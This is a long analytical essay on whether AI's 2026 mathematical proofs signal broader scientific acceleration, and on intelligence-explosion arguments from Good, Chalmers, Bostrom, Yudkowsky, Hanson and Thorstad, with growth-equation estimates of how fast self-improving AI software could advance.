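Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, cut the original 17-million-line proof to about 76,000 lines within five days of its release. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read the original but only a little over five weeks to read the shorter version, though reading the code would not be enough to understand it. The original's length therefore does not show that no person could follow the reasoning, and Deutsch's view that people can eventually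 understand anything has survived so far.

### More thinking or better thinking

It is unclear how much of this success came from the quality of the AI's thinking rather than the quantity. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million, according to a Guardian report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. That sounds like a lot of thinking, whatever its quality. The physicist Edward Witten made a similar point about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of much of particle physics. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

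The Riemann proof is a better candidate for superhuman quality, but a person guided it. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff reposted as *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but, according to Anthropic, produced a related result.

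Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may also have been close to a proof without AI. He released an unfinished draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, after nearly 12 years of work. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said the draft was credible and had no major gaps. If it holds up, AI probably solved the most famous problem in mathematics at most a few years before humans would have.

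Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians may be able to say in a year or two whether the proof contains such an idea and whether Claude or Alpöge came up with it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, already thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players in 2016.

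### Wang's inference and the other sciences

Wang concluded more broadly from the proof that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle for AI. He considers the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem ever devised, and he reasons that an AI that can solve it is intelligent enough for the hardest problems in nearly every other field. According to Raj, Wang cited a precedent from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a mathematics competition for teenagers. Wang thinks those problems demand more raw intelligence than most office work. Over the next two years, developers supplied much of the missing knowledge and context, and AI became very good at programming.

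That precedent isn't general enough to support Wang's argument, because programs, like proofs, are easy to test. His argument also ranks all intellectual problems on one scale of difficulty, although AI's abilities are very uneven. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Wang's own example shows that intellectual difficulty may matter little. Business Today quotes his remark that many physicists would call the discovery of the atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. He may be right about the theory, but the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and spent most of its budget on factories that produced uranium and plutonium. An AI would still have needed those factories, however quickly it worked out the theory.

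The most important difference between mathematics and other sciences is how much time and money it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. One of Sutherland's programs checked the whole Riemann proof in three minutes and 15 seconds. If one idea in 10,000 is right, an AI with a check that fast can generate 10,000 ideas and keep the one that works. If each test is instead a laboratory experiment that costs $100,000, finding the right idea could cost $1 billion. An AI can therefore succeed in mathematics by trying many ideas, but success in experimental science depends more on guessing right early, an ability that the results of 2026 hardly test.

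Some of AI's advantages in mathematics should still carry over to other sciences. Smith quotes a report that most of AI's early help with the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems was an improved form of literature search, which is just as useful in biology. AI can also test many ideas cheaply in fields with good simulations, such as chip design. But even a proof about physics may not change physics much. Witten calls the Yang–Mills result a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. He thinks solving the other half of the problem, which might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons, is "pretty far off" because there is no earlier work like Balaban's for an AI to build on.

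## The argument for an intelligence explosion

People who expect AI to far surpass the best human researchers usually base that expectation on recursive self-improvement. The argument that recursive self-improvement would cause an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old.

### From Good to Bostrom

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a few sentences. With its unstated step filled in, it runs as follows:

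- People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
- Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
- The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

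Ord points out that the repetition in the fourth step is only implicit in Good's text. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He favoured building such a machine, and his essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, but nobody designs an advanced computer alone. A machine could beat every individual engineer and still design worse chips than a company that employs 10,000 of them. Running many copies of the machine might solve this problem, though he doesn't mention copies in his argument.

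Good also said that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because he gave no reason to expect the gains to stay constant from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before. No machine is then ever more than 22% better than the first, even though each improves on its designer. If the gain instead stays at 10%, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as good as the first machine.

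The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out an argument for an intelligence explosion. He used "AI" for a system at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

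Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible.

The step to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking gains in the example above, but it doesn't determine how long the explosion takes. With gains of 10% per generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations, which is about 17 months if each generation takes a week and 36 years if each takes six months.

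Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right.

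Chalmers made a more lasting contribution by showing that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at AI research, and a correlation between that ability and the other abilities we care about, such as skill at physics. Skill at AI research could grow explosively without improving skill at physics very much.

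In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the fixed proportion with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The formula is hard to dispute given these definitions, but it usefully separates how much work the AIs do from how hard the work is. Suppose AIs do all the work, and their effort is proportional to their intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and only linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

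In Bostrom's example of the hyperbolic case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. These numbers follow if human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the AI starts by contributing as much effort as the humans do. The time it takes to reach *x* times the starting level is then

18 × (1 − log₂(1 + 1/*x*)) months.

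The system needs more than 17 months to become a hundred times more intelligent, and about another week to reach a thousand times.

Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance from the history of computers, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled their capacity every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to sustain Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was increasing, which is true of the effort per doubling. But Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, and a chip gained some three million times as many transistors over the same period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom's historical argument therefore holds if intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors, and fails if it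 grows in proportion to the number of doublings. Thorstad argues separately that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and who gets ahead

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets on "cognitive reinvestment", or thinking used to produce a better thinker. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission causes slightly more than one further fission on average and dies out if it causes slightly fewer. A small difference in the return on thinking could similarly determine whether the process leads to an intelligence explosion or dies out.

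Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. He argued that this growth would have stopped early if each enlargement had been much less useful than the one before. Evolution also got no better at designing brains as the brains improved, so these gains came without any feedback. This evidence is suggestive, but the growth did eventually stop. It also shows only that larger brains helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, not how much they improved research ability.

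Yudkowsky's better argument is that an AI could use its discoveries to improve the system it thinks with, which people have never done. Scientists have used their discoveries to make better instruments, computers and universities, but they still think with brains of the same basic design. Engineers doubled the speed of chips at fairly regular intervals while their own thinking got no faster. If the engineers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have let them work twice as fast on the next.

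Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepted that growth could be rapid, but doubted that a single project could start small and overtake everyone else. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, every 1,000 years in the age of farming and every 15 years in the industrial age. Another jump of similar size could make it double every month or faster.

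Robin Hanson pointed out that no small group took over the world by inventing farming. Britain led the Industrial Revolution, and other countries copied its methods within decades. In his view, innovation consists mostly of many small improvements by many people, which spread through trade, imitation and staff who change jobs. He saw "intelligence" as a name for a large collection of useful tools and knowledge, and argued that a project that tried to build all of them itself would fall behind projects that bought them from others. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could keep its improvements inside a single system, and that a few insights into how minds work might be worth more than a lot of accumulated knowledge.

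Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the dispute in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Within three days, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general design can replace centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task with fixed rules.

Language models have since provided some evidence for both views. They acquire many different abilities from one general training method, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but they learn them from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Several companies have also stayed within months of one another, so improvements do spread between them. This is only limited evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects one project to pull away when its AI can carry on AI research without people,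 and no company has yet had such an AI.

The dispute affects who or what would be "ahead". In Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI system leaves behind the rest of the world, including other companies and their AIs. In Hanson's, an economy of people, firms and many AIs moves far beyond where humans alone would have been. In both, the new technology might be what unaided humans would have taken another 10,000 years to develop. But in Hanson's scenario many people would own, buy and use it, even if few understood it, so it would be misleading to say that AI was ahead of humanity.

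Fast growth also makes small leads more important. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If progress were a thousand times faster than normal, a three-month lead would equal 250 years of progress at the normal rate. This narrows the disagreement, because even if Hanson is right that everyone follows closely, the leader might still have a short time to use technology that nobody else had.

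### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad gives five objections to the assumption that AI's intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate over several orders of magnitude. He doesn't deny that AI could reach the human level.

One of Thorstad's objections is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too, and that even a small increase in difficulty becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

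Defenders of the explosion mostly accept this, but reply that the workforce compounds too. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the effort each advance requires. Thorstad's example of Moore's law is encouraging for them. An 18-fold rise in effort over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If AIs did the research and every doubling of computing power doubled their number, each doubling would take less time than the last. Ten doublings would take 2.3 years if the first took one year. If each doubling instead took three times as much effort as the last, the ten would take 113 years.

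This calculation overstates the case for an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast and that new chips don't require new factories. But it does show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on the ratio economists call *r*, and Moore's law may not be a good guide to the value of *r* for AI software.

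Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't speed up limit how much the whole process can. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He adds that decades of work on algorithms may have left little room to improve them.

The usual reply is that software can improve without new factories, so an explosion could run on existing chips. AI researchers would still need those chips for experiments, and economists disagree about how much this would slow them down. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied spending by four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another,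 which accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments, they could not. Data on four companies aren't enough to show which model is right, so Thorstad's objection remains unresolved.

Judging whether a change is an improvement could be another bottleneck. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that most of today's self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one method, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers. This stops helping after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse. Even systems that rewrite their own code depend on tests designed by people. The paper revives the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones, in a process that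 can become explosive.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the threshold is a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own workings, which they don't think current language models fully have. But human engineers improve AI without a complete model of their own brains. The loops they review also mostly adjust one existing model. An AI that trained a new model from scratch and tested it on proofs and programs would be making a larger change and would have a better way to judge it.

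Thorstad's third reason is that every process of growth eventually meets physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Ord agrees that growth has limits, and says he isn't sure anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite. But he replies that a limit can be many orders of magnitude away, in which case an explosive model could describe nearly the whole rise and be wrong only about the end.

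The human brain shows that current chips are not at the physical limit. By a rough estimate, a brain does as many operations a second as an H100 chip but uses 20 watts instead of 700. This shows that a 35-fold gain in energy efficiency is possible, which is well short of many orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues think that growth in finite systems typically slows long before a singularity, but that nobody knows at what point automated AI research would slow.

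Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

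El Louadi (2025) gives a more recent version of this objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks. El Louadi also wrote that no AI had ever shown sustained self-improvement on its own. This was a fair point against claims that an explosion had begun, but it can't show what will happen once AI does most of the research.

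Whether gains are linear depends on the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) and the discussion that followed its announcement contain a better reply. In that discussion, a critic objected that doubling a model's thinking time doesn't double the quality of its answers. Kirk-Giannini answered that doubling the number of AI researchers means working on more problems at once, which doesn't require better answers to any one of them. He imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer. A company that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. The critic thought that a company of Avas would share all her blind spots.

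Kirk-Giannini's reply answers Thorstad's objection, but it changes the conclusion. Ord notes that models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describe an efficiency explosion, or more exactly a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. They explain how the world could get billions of AI researchers as good as today's best people, but not how it could get one as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

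Finally, Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but that its defenders have offered only a few suggestive considerations. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a similar complaint, that nobody has investigated the assumptions behind the singularity in much detail. As a warning, Thorstad cites a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked in the 1960s, and the population that month was a little over eight billion. Still, the hyperbola had fitted about two thousand years of data before it failed, so accelerating growth can last a long time.

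Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is easier to defend, and they consider it nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes the strong growth assumptions plausible. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* says that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

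Someone who worries about safety can reasonably retreat to the weak version, since an AI doesn't have to be thousands of years ahead to be dangerous. The weak version is much less useful to someone who claims tens of thousands of years of progress. Thorstad's demand for evidence therefore applies in full to that claim, and the published replies don't yet meet it.

### From better AI to years of progress

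Even a strong intelligence explosion would not by itself put AI any particular number of years ahead in science. Chalmers's correlation between skill at AI research and other skills might be weak, so an AI could improve enormously at AI research but much less at choosing experiments in cell biology. An explosion would also not prove the other two premises, that thinking turns into technology without long waits and that enough remains to be discovered.

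People who expect an explosion don't necessarily expect thousands of years of progress from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts only a century's worth.

If the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' central estimate for one company each needed only a thousandth as much computing power, the same chips could run 20 billion, nearly 1,700 times the world's human research workforce. If progress were proportional to research effort, they would take about six years to make as much progress as today's human researchers would make in 10,000. If a tenth of the work consisted of experiments that could go no faster than they do today, they would need about a thousand years.

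## The growth equations of self-improving AI

Good argued that machines would keep designing better machines, but he gave no way to calculate how fast. An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies can be used for this. Chan and colleagues apply it to a software explosion, in which AIs improve AI programs and training methods while the number of chips stays the same. The equation gives a condition for progress to accelerate and, with a few measurements, can be used to estimate dates.

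### The equation and its threshold

The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of AI software. If a new method gives the same result with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. The left side is the speed at which *A* grows. *E* is research effort, the total research labour at work at one time. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so λ is below 1 if they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly discoveries get harder. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research as the last.

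With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the growth rate falls as software improves. Jones's economies kept growing because their populations did. Full automation would do the same for AI research much faster, because better software provides more researchers. If 20 million AIs find a way to run each of them with half the computing power, the same chips can run 40 million. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and putting this into the equation gives

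growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, though it never quite stops. If *r* stays above 1, software quality becomes infinite on a definite date, so the equation must become wrong before then. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical and computational limits. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which has the same threshold.)

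*E* is exactly proportional to *A* only if *A* measures how efficiently an AI uses compute when it runs. Software progress can also reduce the compute needed for training, which lets a company train a better AI instead of running more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that such an improvement raises the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, but admit this is questionable. It isn't known how many ordinary researchers an exceptional one is worth.

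### Estimates of *r*

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for three areas of AI research: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each area and output by how quickly new methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result.

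Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. The table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
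| 0.4 | 1.52 times | An eighth of today's after five years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | A third of today's after five years |
| 1 | The same | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | Ten times today's after 31 months |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times | Ten times today's after 9 months |
| 3.2 | 0.22 times | Ten times today's after 5 months |

The estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so it would have looked like a smaller advance if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

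Estimates of *r* could also be too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools better. Papers on one subject also leave out useful work on others. Ho and Whitfill's example is residual connections, a standard part of language models that owes a lot to research on computer vision. They suspect that counting academic research alongside the work of AI companies would raise *r*. Academic research has grown more slowly, so the same improvement in software would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

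Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which measures effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing. From late 2022, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models needed about a third as much training each year for the same performance. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort. If staff get the remaining third, then

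*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96,

where 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 are the same growth rates in continuous form. This is just below the threshold, so the choice of method can turn a forecast of acceleration into one of slowdown. The method also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, for which Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence quite weak.

This evidence suggests that *r* is as likely as not to be above 1, but it doesn't show that an explosion is likely. The estimates come from human research using growing stocks of chips, while an explosion would involve AI research using a fixed stock.

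### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so it takes only 76% as long as the doubling before. For progress to become ten times faster, software quality must double

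log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.

They round this up to nine doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, all nine take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The value of λ in this example is hard to believe. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although larger groups usually duplicate more work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They think there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that estimates of the ratio are more reliable. But the 17-month figure also depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, β is 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17.

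The equation gives absurd results if research effort jumps. Replacing 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AIs would multiply effort by 10,000. With λ at 1.40, progress would become about 400,000 times faster, and software quality would double every 30 seconds before the AIs had improved themselves. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting their example at today's pace, as if the new workforce brought no immediate gain.

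Ho and Whitfill trace the problem to Jones's equation, which puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not finish their research in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have tested Jones's equation on economies where research grows by a few percent a year. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an equation in which the useful amount of research effort depends on how good the software already is, which is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

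### Why a much faster pace adds few years

Chan and colleagues stop at a tenfold speed-up. The table continues their example with the same values of λ and β.

| Pace compared with today | Doublings so far | Total gain in software quality | Time the same gain would take at today's pace | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.5 | 370-fold | 3.2 years | 2 weeks |
| 100 times | 17 | 130,000-fold | 6.4 years | 33 hours |
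| 10,000 times | 34 | 18 billion-fold | 13 years | 20 minutes |
| 1 million times | 51 | 2.4 million billion-fold | 19 years | 12 seconds |

All of this would happen within 19 months if the equation held. But by the time progress was 10,000 times faster, the AIs would have made only about 13 years' worth of software progress, because the pace would rise so steeply that they would spend almost no time at any particular speed. To make 10,000 years of progress in one year, they would have to keep up the 10,000-fold pace for the whole year, and software quality would have to double nearly 27,000 times.

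Twenty thousand years of progress at today's pace would be about 53,000 doublings, which would multiply software quality by roughly 10^16,000. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Efficiency can't improve that much. If training a model takes 10²⁷ operations today, halving that number 90 times leaves a single operation. Ninety doublings of efficiency take 34 years at today's pace, so that model allows at most 34 years' worth of this kind of progress, however clever the AIs are.

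The practical limit is probably much closer. Under the earlier assumptions, an AI writes 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work and uses 100 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 10¹⁷ operations for the day. After an 18 billion-fold gain in running efficiency, it would need fewer than six million, which a home computer of the 1980s could do in minutes. So little calculation seems very unlikely to replace a day of expert research, so the third row of the table is probably unachievable if the gains must come from running AIs more efficiently.

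Defining software quality in terms of ability could avoid these limits. A new AI might count as 10^16,000 times better than an old one if the old methods would need that much more computing power to match it. But nobody could test such a claim, and the number would not show how much more the new AI could do.

This rules out an AI that is 20,000 years ahead in software efficiency at today's pace, but not one that is 20,000 years ahead in medicine or physics, because a year of progress in those fields is a different unit. At today's pace, it takes less than four years to achieve the thousandfold gain in efficiency that would let one company run 20 billion AI researchers. Thousands of years of scientific progress would have to come from the research they then carried out.

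### Solomonoff's model

In 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a simpler explosion, which Ord retells. At first, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AIs that run on those computers take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years, but it makes them think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computers become infinitely fast four years after the AIs take over.

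Here too, the AIs do little thinking during the explosion itself. Each doubling of their speed takes two years of their own time, so they are a thousand times faster after ten doublings, or 20 years of thought, and a million times faster after 20 doublings, or 40 years. If their speed then levelled off, they would do another 19,000 years of thinking in the following week. Harris's 20,000 years in a week could therefore come after an explosion, provided that the AIs' speed stopped rising only once it was very high and they kept running.

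Solomonoff's assumption of steady doubling is too generous, because Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital. But the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that Solomonoff's conclusion requires only a quadratic speed-up, in which the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first. A linear speed-up, in which the tenth generation is ten times as fast, would not be enough. The thousandth generation would arrive after about 15 years and the millionth after about 29, but speed would never become infinite.

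### Generation time

Solomonoff's explosion works because each round of improvement is shorter than the last. Ord argues that the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, matters more than most recent growth models imply. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AIs better researchers. But a discovery often can't improve them until the next AI model is trained, and training can take three months or more.

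If every round takes the same time, software quality can't become infinite by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit before it and each adds a finite amount, however large. For example, if growth speed is proportional to the square of *A*, a continuous model reaches infinity on a definite date, but a model with rounds of fixed length produces double exponential growth, which is extremely fast but always finite.

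Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet the first condition, because their total never exceeds two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit, and even enormous improvements in each round can't make up for that. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

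Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord imagines an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the AI would be about 80 million times better after two years, but never infinitely better. He also finds continuous equations that behave this way. In one, each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred that equation because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

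The length of a round also affects how soon an explosion would become noticeable. Under Chan and colleagues' equation, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. If the AIs improved only when a new model finished training, every three months, and research went on at a constant speed in between, this would take about 27 months. At that speed, software quality would double every two weeks under the equation, much less time than a training run takes today.

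Training runs may get shorter. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so AIs could keep speeding up both, according to *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

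Ord still expects a minimum. Some kinds of self-improvement take only seconds, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its instructions and tools. Better ways to train a model take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks the fastest kinds would soon run out of useful changes if nothing else about the AI improved. An AI that kept rewriting its instructions might get somewhat better, but its underlying model would stay the same.

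If there is a minimum length for each round, Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AIs take over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, software quality levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

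The minimum time per round limits how much faster progress can get. If each round doubled software quality and took at least two weeks, progress would never be more than about ten times faster than today. The 34 doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would then take at least 16 months. That is still extraordinarily fast, but a company or government would have time to notice and respond. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

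The ceiling might be far below the best possible mind. Ord lists several possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips and neural networks and a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. An explosion could also stop because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and a forecast of the first year's speed is little help in predicting where the process would end.

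### Computing power for experiments

In a software explosion the number of chips stays fixed, so the AIs could end up with far more ideas than they can test. Whether this would stop the explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu, whose two models gave opposite answers, measure how easily researchers can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it per researcher. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and an explosion still requires only that *r* be above 1. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research effort no matter how many AIs there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which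 Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. The basic version of their model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could easily replace one with the other.

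The other version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a billion extra AI researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

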